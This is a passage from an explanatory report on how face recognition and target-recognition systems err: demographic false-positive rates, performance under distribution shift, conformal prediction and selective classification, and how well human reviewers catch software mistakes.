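The real database is also about 92 times as large as the test gallery. If every comparison carries the same independent risk of a false positive, an FPIR of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to about 17% (1 − 0.998⁹²). At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, but by the 3/n rule that result is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,300, which would become about 7% in the full database. The uncertainty is even greater because the searches involved only 401 people. These estimates are rough, and the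 true rates could be much lower if the software adjusts its scores for gallery size or if the false positives came from a few unusual faces.

### How an average hides the people most at risk

The overall FPIR of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 is an average across NPL's volunteers, who were fairly evenly divided between the groups. White men make up 69% of British police arrests in the figures NPL used. Weighting the test results to match those arrests lowers the average FPIR to about 0.6%. The rate for Black women is still 9.9%, but they account for so few of the arrests that they hardly affect the average.

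NPL did a similar calculation at a threshold of 0.70 to see whose photographs would come up. With probes that matched the arrest figures, Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the strangers ranked first. White men were 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those strangers. Part of this difference comes from the artificial gallery, which had as many photographs of Black women as of White men. If the real database has fewer photographs of Black women, they will come up less often.

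NIST has found even larger differences with some algorithms. For a 2025 explanation, it used high-quality portraits to search a gallery of 727,975 border photographs. It set each algorithm's match threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. One algorithm's rate was about 19 times as high for West African women and 200 times as high for East Asian women, so about 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery would have returned a false match. Another algorithm's rate never exceeded three times its rate for Eastern European women.

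The gallery's makeup explains some of this, since there were more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. The makeup can also hide a difference between groups. West African women were the smallest group, so a search for one of them had fewer chances to produce a false match. NIST corrected for this by estimating the false match rate per comparison, which for West African women was about 60 times the European women's rate with one algorithm and about 4 times with another.

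Average error rates for one-to-one comparison can also differ greatly from the rates for particular groups. When NIST set a program from Innovatrics to an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Both rates are higher than the overall rate, probably because the overall rate includes many easy comparisons between people of different sexes, ages and origins.

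NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false positives mainly to similar faces, and says some groups can have more of them because developers trained the software on too few photographs of those groups. Misses have more to do with problems in the photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person.

Some critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too clean to show how the software behaves in real use. NIST accepts that it lacks some kinds of poor pictures, but replies that large differences in false positives between groups appear even with good portraits. Poor pictures may widen or narrow these differences, depending on the algorithm. This seems right, and it means nobody can work out a police force's group differences on CCTV by adding a fixed margin to NIST's figures.

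### Blurred pictures, video and drones

Poor pictures can raise strangers' scores as well as cause misses. Grother describes a face of 32 by 24 pixels that got a high score against a picture of somebody else. At a given threshold, the false match rate rises at low resolution and as the head turns away from the camera. Turning the head also raises the miss rate. A threshold that keeps false positives rare on portraits may therefore not do so on small or sideways faces.

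Video gives the software more chances, because one good frame may be enough. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, report how 31 algorithms from 11 developers did on footage of people moving through public places. For each type of footage, the testers compared the best miss rates from 2015 and 2024 while allowing the same number of false positives:

| Footage | Size of gallery | Minutes of footage | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
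|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 600 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 7,995 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport-style concourse | 48,000 | 2,883 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 699 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large, and the 2015 figures are now out of date. However, the arena results allowed a false positive about every 40 minutes with a gallery of only 480 people. The best algorithm still missed one person in five in the journalists' footage, which remained difficult because people often turned their heads and the gallery pictures were also uncontrolled.

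The testers could not calculate a false positive identification rate (FPIR) in 2015 because they did not know how many people appeared in the footage. The 2024 tests used videos with a known number of people. Police also do not know how many people pass their live cameras. If the software counts one passer-by as several faces, dividing false alerts by faces scanned understates the error rate per person.

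The 2024 evaluation also included faces filmed from 300, 650 and 1,000 metres with a long lens. The gallery had 48,000 people, and the testers set the false positive rate at 1%. At 300 metres, recognition was possible even when warm air distorted the picture. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond, even though the people filmed were cooperating.

Another set of images came from cameras on poles and drones, at distances from close range to over a kilometre, and showed people standing still or walking around. The two galleries averaged 559 people, who had supplied high-quality pictures from various angles and often video. An army looking for someone from a drone may have one old photograph of him and a far larger gallery. He may also be trying to hide his face, and the evaluation did not cover attempts to evade recognition. Its results show that recognition from the air can work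 in some conditions, but they do not provide a usable error rate for an attack.

### Are modern algorithms accurate enough?

The strongest evidence on the police's side comes from actual use. POST reports that in 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live cameras raised 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct. About 0.5% of alerts were wrong, and the cameras led to 962 arrests. These results are better evidence about those deployments than a laboratory score would be.

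The figures do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Ten false alerts are also too few to measure how errors differ between ethnic groups. The result does not apply to searches of a large database after a crime.

Vendors also say that the best algorithms no longer treat groups differently. Idemia's technology chief said in 2025 that "biases are no longer measurable" in its algorithm (Biometric Update, *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*). *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the American technology think tank ITIF, had already argued that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives. NIST's 2019 study partly supports this. It found that many algorithms produced more false positives for African American women in mugshot searches, but that the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price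 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

Large differences are avoidable, so a police force should ask why it is buying software that has them. But NIST's 2025 explanation found that leading algorithms generally distribute errors unevenly, with some exceptions. Whether a difference is measurable also depends on the test. NPL found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.85, but a very clear one at 0.80 with the same software and volunteers. A vendor that claims its software has no measurable difference should give the threshold and the number of people tested.

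The claim also covers only the vendor's own algorithm. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that customers are less likely to encounter the weak algorithms in NIST's tests, because many are at an early stage of development. But when NPL tested the software used by Britain's national police database, it was a Cognitec program from 2020. Cognitec had already reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has also had NPL test an Idemia algorithm for a new national service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), but ordering new software does not reduce the old program's errors.

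The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office says that the regulator learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) concluded that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

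The vendors are right about what the best software can do with a good photograph of someone in the gallery. Those results are weak evidence about false positives when an older program searches a gallery of millions for a match to a poor still. Police could measure much of the difference themselves. NIST recommends running large batches of test searches on the system in use and setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. NPL's 401 volunteers have already agreed to let police use their pictures in further evaluations. If police checked which volunteers are in the full national database and then searched it for all of them, they would have measured rates to replace the rough estimates of 7% and 17%.

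## How can a report allow for conditions that were never tested?

In December 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described how an experimental target-recognition program had failed in a trial. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%.

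The 90% is not the program's accuracy at the old angle. Simpson gave no figure for that, and Defense One reports only that the program did well when conditions were perfect. Both numbers are rough because they come from spoken remarks, without a count of images. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, and any of the three changes could have caused the failure.

The program is now several years old, but newer software has the same weakness. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. Networks trained at a single angle identified 83–89% of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Random guessing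 would give 2.5%. Each network had only 230 training images per vehicle type, so a military program with more data might do better.

### How conditions change

A difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift. It can take three forms, which often occur together:

- The inputs change, for example because of fog or a new camera angle. The right label for any given image stays the same, since a rocket launcher seen from above is still a rocket launcher. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
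- The base rate changes. Launchers look as they did before, but there are fewer of them among the vehicles.
- A feature changes its meaning, usually because people adapt. If software recognises launchers by their metal rails, crews may cover the rails, and a lorry with visible rails is then more likely to be carrying pipes.

Suppose a program flags vehicles as launchers and attaches a confidence of 91% to every flag. The counts below are invented.

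| Situation | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 9% |
| Inputs change (haze) | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 43% |
| Base rate changes | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 52% |
| Meaning changes (crews cover the rails) | 200 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 57% |

The stated confidence is 91% in every row. This matches the original test, where 91% of flags are right, but in the other rows only 57%, 48% and 43% are right.

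A changed base rate is the easiest change to correct for. The program still flags 90% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles, so a flag still has a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying this by the new prior odds of 1 to 99 gives the correct probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher, 48%. This correction requires knowing or estimating the new base rate, but not retesting the program.

Haze changes both error rates, and the new rates cannot be calculated without data from hazy images. A change in what the images mean is worse, because the images may look completely familiar and a new test may soon be out of date. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraudsters who keep changing their tactics to avoid detection. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points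 out that standard corrections for covariate shift also assume that the new conditions do not depend on the system's training data. An enemy who studies the software and adapts to it could break that assumption too.

### Testing closer to the case

The simplest precaution is to report error rates separately for different kinds of image. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) did this with computer-generated faces. They varied contrast, brightness, blur, head position and resolution one at a time, and searched a gallery of 167 faces with an open-source program. Half the searches were for faces that were not in the gallery.

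Misses increased as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, although many also occurred when pictures had low contrast or were too bright. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that good pictures raise the scores of strangers as well as those of the right person. But *Peepers & Pixels* notes that heavy blur or very low resolution can increase the false positive identification rate, and NIST has reported high scores between strangers in tiny images. The difference may come from the software, the threshold or the artificial blur. A police force therefore cannot apply one program's breakdown of errors by picture quality to another program.

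Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that face recognition remained more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even on the worst images. Their gallery of 167 is far too small to support that conclusion for police searches, which may cover millions of faces.

A breakdown by image quality assumes that the tester has listed the factors that matter. Shaya found an easily overlooked factor, the background. After he removed the vehicle from every radar image, a network trained on what remained still named the right vehicle type 63% of the time, because the background differed systematically between types. In a separate test with complete images, accuracy was 97% in the scenes used for training and 23% in new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 31%. A table of results by angle and resolution would not have revealed the background's effect.

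The alternative is to test the system under conditions like those of the case. Under the voice-comparison consensus by Morrison and colleagues, an examiner can use an existing validation report if its speakers and recording conditions are similar enough to those in the case. If not, the examiner can collect suitable recordings and run a new test. Measuring properties such as background noise, length of speech and file compression can help the examiner judge how far the test data differ from the case.

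The consensus also lets an examiner estimate performance from several existing reports, with an explanation. Shaya's results show how far off such estimates can be. A network trained at 15 degrees was right 88% of the time at that angle, 55% at 30 degrees, 41% at 45 and 22% at 60. A straight line between the first and last figures gives estimates of 66% at 30 degrees and 44% at 45, both too high. Extending a line through the first two figures gives estimates that are far too low, just over 20% at 45 degrees and an impossible negative value at 60.

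Police can stage new pictures of volunteers using the camera that recorded a crime, but armies can't easily photograph an opponent's missiles from every angle. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly use artificial images for training instead. Such images might also serve for testing, but Shaya warns that simulated and measured radar images still differ, so testers would have to check the simulated images against real ones.

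### Spotting unfamiliar images

Software can also check whether an input resembles the data from its tests. One common method turns the new image into a vector, measures its distance from the vectors of the test images and raises a warning if the distance is large. This works only if whatever causes errors also moves the vector away from those of the test images. A lorry carrying pipes can look exactly like the launchers in the test, so the system may misidentify it without raising a warning.

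A warning also does not measure how much the error rate has changed. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, examined eight tasks of predicting business records, such as payment terms, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight. Performance barely changed in one task and collapsed in three, and the size of the detected shift was almost useless for telling these outcomes apart.

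Lee had more success with a measure of how heavily a model relied on its most important feature. Models that relied on it more heavily tended to fail worse. But the measure worked well for only one family of models and poorly for neural networks, which face recognition uses. It also wrongly flagged a task in which performance fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

For aerial images, a simpler check uses only the viewing angle, which the aircraft's equipment normally records. The software can compare this angle with those in the training images for each type of vehicle, and Shaya suggests passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. To test the effect of such a gap, he trained networks on all 40 types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified 9% of the images of the other ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30 types they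 had been trained on at that angle.

Accuracy on the 30 complete types was 69%, so a user who tried only those might think the program worked reasonably well from that angle. Shaya calls the mistakes confident identifications, but his experiment counted labels and did not report confidence. The networks also had no way to answer "unknown".

### Refusing to answer

A selective classifier is a program that answers "unknown" unless its confidence score is above a cut-off. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a way to choose the cut-off with a guarantee. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among cases that score above the cut-off, and picks a cut-off that keeps this bound below a chosen limit. A tester who tries many cut-offs on the same data needs a stricter calculation. The guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the test cases.

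A guarantee of this kind is useful only if low confidence picks out the likely mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that ordinary recalibration does little to make confidence better at this. If recalibration lowers one score from 0.9 to 0.7 and another from 0.8 to 0.5, the first case still ranks above the second. A program that refuses its least confident 20% of cases will therefore refuse the same ones as before. In the paper's experiments on photographs of everyday objects and animals, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking more than recalibration did.

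Rabanser and Papernot found that programs got worse at ranking cases by confidence when tested on distorted photographs and on cancer slides from a different hospital. After the programs refused the cases they were least confident about, the rest were no longer mainly easy ones, and the programs became "over-confidently wrong". The Air Force program probably would not have refused many images, since its stated confidence was 90%.

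When a system declines to answer, that protects people only if the user responds cautiously. Nobody gets arrested on the output of a wanted-person search that gives no answer, but if software that checks an area for civilians gives no answer, they are protected only if the operator assumes they may be there.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For example, if a program classifies vehicles as launchers, lorries or buses, the user can require the set to contain the right label at least 90% of the time.

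1. Collect images with known answers that the program has not trained on. This example uses 19, which is enough to show the method.
2. Give each image a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. If it gave the correct label 0.95, the score is 0.05.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Suppose the last three scores are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The 18th is 0.70.
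4. For a new image, include every label whose strangeness score would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

| New image | Launcher | Lorry | Bus | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | launcher |
| Doubtful | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | launcher, lorry |
| Very poor | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | launcher, lorry, bus |

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its true strangeness score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds even if the program is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate program will produce large sets.

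A stronger guarantee requires more images with known answers. For 99%, the position would be 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. The method then has to include every label, so the set is useless because it rules nothing out. A useful set requires at least 99 images at 99% and at least 999 at 99.9%.

The reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 20 images were equally likely to arrive in any order. If 19 of them show vehicles from the side and the new one shows a vehicle from above, the new image is not equally likely to take every position in the ranking, so the 90% figure no longer follows.

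### Weighting for changed inputs

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to cases where the mix of inputs has changed. It gives each image a weight:

weight = how common this kind of image is in use ÷ how common it was in the test

Suppose 90% of the test images were taken by day and 10% at night, but half of the images in use will be night images. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 and each night image gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so a night image counts nine times as much as a day image when the user sets the cut-off. The new image also gets a weight, and its unknown score is treated as infinitely high as a precaution. With 100 test images, half of the test data's total weight would come from just ten night images.

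The weighted guarantee assumes that the same image would have the same label in both settings, so it does not cover people who adapt. It also requires correct weights, which users normally have to estimate. Above all, the test must contain some images of the new kind. If there were no night images, the calculation would divide by zero. For the same reason, the Air Force could not have estimated how well its program would work from above by weighting side views.

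### Why average coverage promises nothing about one case

Coverage is the share of a model's sets that contain the right label. A model can have an average coverage of 90% and still fail on every unfamiliar case. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its sets can contain the right label for every familiar case and for none of the others.

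A guarantee for every individual image would cover untested conditions, but limited data generally can't provide one unless the user makes strong assumptions or accepts enormous prediction sets. A user can get a separate guarantee for each group chosen in advance, such as day and night images, if each group has enough test images.

Even with 90% coverage, a vehicle labelled "launcher" may have far less than a 90% chance of being one. Suppose one of 1,000 vehicles is a launcher, and the program labels it correctly but also labels ten lorries as launchers. If it labels all the others correctly, coverage is 99%, but 10 of the 11 sets that contain only "launcher" are wrong. This happens because launchers are rare, and the base rate affects face matches in the same way.

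In a face search, the person being searched for may not be in the gallery, and then any set of names is wrong. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that standard conformal methods can only return labels that appear in the data. The paper develops a version that allows for people never seen before, but it still needs exchangeable data.

### Do these methods hold up under shift?

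Lee's pandemic experiment shows how much the coverage of conformal prediction can vary. The models learned from records from before February 2020, and Lee used records from February to July to set the conformal cut-offs for a target coverage of 90%. On other records from those months, coverage ranged from 84% to almost 100% across the eight tasks. After July it ranged from 12% to 100%. The falls ranged from 0.1 to 77 percentage points, although all eight tasks covered the same period. The experiment used business records rather than images, but it shows that good coverage before a change does not indicate how far coverage will fall afterward.

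Several newer methods reduce the loss of coverage, often at a price:

- *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) changed the mixture of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction missed its target for some mixtures, while three adapted methods met it for all of them. A separate method that prepared for the worst case also met the target every time but greatly exceeded it, which generally means that its sets were larger than necessary.
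- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used images from the new conditions without known answers, and let the program's own guesses stand in for them. This recovered some of the lost coverage but made the sets larger. Their guarantee requires a limit on how far the images have changed.
- Zhou and colleagues train a second model to predict where the first will fail. Their method restores the average guarantee and improves coverage for difficult cases, but it needs a small set of correctly labelled examples from the new conditions.

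The last requirement is realistic for a bank that eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent. It is much harder to meet for airstrikes, where the target's true identity may never be known.

*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) describes a related method, closer to face recognition, that compares pairs of images and is meant to keep false matches at a chosen rate. It combines the two new images with reference images of different objects, forms every possible pair and accepts the new pair only if its score ranks near the top. The false match rate was almost exactly as intended when the new objects came from the same pool as the reference objects, but ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the intended rate when they came from different product categories. With a more common way of setting the threshold, it reached 3.37 times the intended rate.

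Khazem tested products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, but no faces. His guarantee covers one-to-one comparison of unrelated objects and excludes deliberately chosen look-alikes. It would not apply to the first result of a police gallery search, because such a search selects look-alikes.

Researchers have also tried to keep a program's stated confidence accurate when conditions change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with realistic changes such as a different scanner or group of patients. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This made confidence more accurate under new conditions but often less accurate under familiar ones. For combined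 groups of models, the extra photographs often made confidence less accurate.

Starting from a large pretrained model and combining several models both generally helped. These are good reasons to prefer some programs over others, but an improvement across eight tasks cannot be used to infer the error rate on a ninth. For radar images, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the vehicle collection that Shaya used, reported no good remedy for large changes of scene or angle.

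### When no error rate is known

All these methods can quantify uncertainty when there is some link between the test and the case. A police force that has tested its software on similar blurred stills can report the errors and an upper bound on the error rate. If only the base rate or the mix of images has changed, it can recalculate the rate and state its assumptions. But for an angle, population or tactic that nobody has tested, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% unless further assumptions are made. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about the data or the freedom to refuse some cases.

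If a system is used in conditions that were never tested, the report should say that its error rate there is unknown and name the condition missing from the tests. It should leave out the system's confidence score, because a reader who sees "90%" beside "untested" will probably remember the 90%. An expert who has good reasons to think the system will still work can give them as an opinion, but not as a percentage, because that would look like a measurement.

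A small test can often replace "unknown" with a rough number, which is more useful to people who have to act quickly. A program that is right 25% of the time would get ten or more of 20 independent images right only about 1.4% of the time, so 20 labelled images from the new angle would very probably have revealed the Air Force program's poor accuracy. They could not have shown that a good program was safe to use, because even 20 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

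## How many of the machine's errors does a human check catch?

A common assurance about face recognition is that a person reviews every match before anyone acts on it. In principle, a reviewer could catch errors even in untested conditions. The number of false matches this check removes depends on how often reviewers accept the particular strangers the software returns as matches.

### When two error rates multiply

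For a search for someone who is not in the gallery,

chance that both err = chance that the software returns a stranger × chance that the reviewer accepts that stranger

Suppose the software returns a stranger in 1 of every 1,000 such searches, and a reviewer mistakes 10% of ordinary pairs of strangers for the same person. If the two make errors independently, the reviewer also accepts 10% of the software's false matches, and the combined error rate is 1 in 10,000. But the software returned those strangers because they look like the person in the probe image. The combined rate rises to 6 in 10,000 if the reviewer accepts 60% of them, and stays at the software's 1 in 1,000 if the reviewer accepts them all.

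Reviewers also reject some correct matches. In the earlier example of street cameras, there were 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones. If the reviewer rejects 10% of the correct alerts, the results are:

| False alerts the reviewer accepts | False alerts left | Correct alerts left | Share of remaining alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 10% | 10 | 81 | 11% |
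| 60% | 60 | 81 | 43% |
| 100% | 100 | 81 | 55% |

In the last row, the check makes the alerts slightly less reliable.

People and software tend to struggle with the same faces. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) compared the answers of 383 people with a network's similarity scores for the same pairs of pictures. When both pictures showed the same person, participants did better on pairs with higher scores (a correlation of 0.56). When the pictures showed two different people, participants did worse on pairs with higher scores, but the link was weak (−0.27). That weak link is mildly reassuring about whether people would catch the network's false matches, but the network classified every pair correctly, so the test contained none.

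*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* suggests that equally accurate algorithms can differ greatly in how well people catch their errors, perhaps because some rely on the same features as people do. A police force that compares only the algorithms' own error rates could therefore buy the one whose mistakes are hardest for reviewers to catch.

### Passport officers and candidate lists

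Experience alone does not make people good at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, and in further tests they did no better than students.

A year later, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on the results of real searches. A Cognitec program searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

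| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff had worked there for eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy. Individual passport officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else.

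White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the whole system under these conditions. This estimate is only a rough guide to police work, where an examiner may have far longer than 18 seconds. Their explanation for the errors is more widely useful. They attribute the errors to the software's ability to find close look-alikes among a million faces, because the age of the photographs cannot explain mistakes on lists that did not include the applicant.

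### Experts and algorithms on the same pairs

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four algorithms on the same 20 difficult pairs of face images. The professionals and the super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces, had three months to finish. Everyone rated how strongly each pair appeared to show the same person.

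The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Who judged the pairs | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
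| 30 facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 (a single score) | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with that algorithm | 1.00 |

Averaging an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Phillips and colleagues infer from this that people and machines have different weaknesses. Only eight of the pairs showed two different people, far too few to establish a false positive rate, and none came from a database search. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) also reports that combining human and machine judgements generally helps, but not for every pairing of a person with a machine.

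People with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person", while forensic examiners are slower and lean neither way. A police force that wants to avoid accusing innocent people should probably prefer the examiners.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

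The examiners in the 2018 study gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's ratings. A police reviewer usually knows that the software has picked out a face, and this can lead the reviewer to rely too heavily on the software's output, which is called automation bias.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment in which 376 volunteers judged pairs of faces. Seeing a label with an earlier decision about a pair shifted their judgements, and it made no difference whether they were told the label came from a computer or a person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger effect when masks hid part of the face. Reviewers may therefore rely on the software most when the picture is poor.

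Carragher and Hancock's participants judged whether 84 pairs of faces showed the same person, then judged another 84 with answers from a simulated system they knew was right 97.6% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, still well below the system's, so they must have overruled many correct answers. They also accepted wrong ones. When the system labelled two strangers as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, although only two pairs tested this. In another experiment, the system made its errors on pairs that at least 89% of people got right without help, and accuracy on those pairs still fell.

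In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people recorded their own answers before seeing the machine's. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with its help. But the machine was wrong about six of the 78 face pairs, and in 138 of the 774 decisions on those six (18%), participants switched from the right answer to the wrong one. They did this for a third of the answers they had called guesses and only 7% of those they had called definite.

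An agency could truthfully say that the software made these participants more accurate, but that would not show that they were a good safeguard against its errors, which is what the assurance about human review implies. Professionals might do better with real errors, since these participants were members of the public and the researchers had planted the errors. The results for passport staff suggest that not all professionals would.

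Other information on the screen can mislead reviewers too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a criminal alongside pictures of three similar-looking men, all presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, but picked all three about equally often. In the other task, they described one man, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes. He received 51% of the picks, about twice as many as either of the others.

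The two results are not directly comparable, because all the faces in the first task were White and all those in the second were Black. The effect of the criminal record is still worrying, because police may count the record twice, once as a reason for suspicion and again when it makes the face seem a closer match. Although "none of them" was always the right answer, 74% of participants picked somebody in the first task and 57% did in the second.

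Reviewers of a very accurate system rarely see an error, which may also make them more likely to miss one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which people compared faces without a machine. They missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Officers whose cameras seldom give a false alert, such as those in the Metropolitan Police, might therefore come to expect every alert to be correct.

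### A witness is not an independent check

Police sometimes ask a witness to confirm a face search result. In a lineup, the witness sees one suspect among several fillers known to be innocent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* calls a lineup fair when every filler is a plausible alternative to the suspect, so that some mistaken witnesses pick fillers instead of an innocent suspect.

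Suppose 55% of witnesses pick the culprit when he is in the lineup, and 60% pick somebody when he is not. In a fair lineup of six, the mistaken picks are spread evenly, so 10% of witnesses pick an innocent suspect. Witnesses are then 5.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of 55 ÷ 10). But a face search chooses a suspect for looking like the culprit, while the fillers may only fit a general description. If an innocent suspect found this way attracts two-thirds of the mistaken picks, or 40% of witnesses, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

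If the search result has a likelihood ratio of 20, an officer who treats the witness as independent would multiply 20 by 5.5 and get 110, but the correct result is about 28. The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues found a similar effect.

A lineup would regain some of its value if the fillers looked as much like the culprit as the suspect does. Software could help find such fillers, but Mueller and colleagues warn that algorithms' ratings of which faces look alike differ from people's, so a lineup assembled by software may still be unfair. Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as an alibi, is a better check on the search.

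### Do the remedies work?

**Hiding the score and rank.** Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Hiding the software's ranking should remove this effect.

Mueller and colleagues' own experiments complicate the case for hiding scores. They tested 110 Londoners with an algorithm that made no errors on the test pairs, showing some people its similarity score and others only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but those who saw only the label leaned more towards "match" and did not allow for borderline cases. A score therefore seems better than a bare label if reviewers have to see one or the other. It is unclear whether a score helps them catch false matches, because the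 algorithm never made one.

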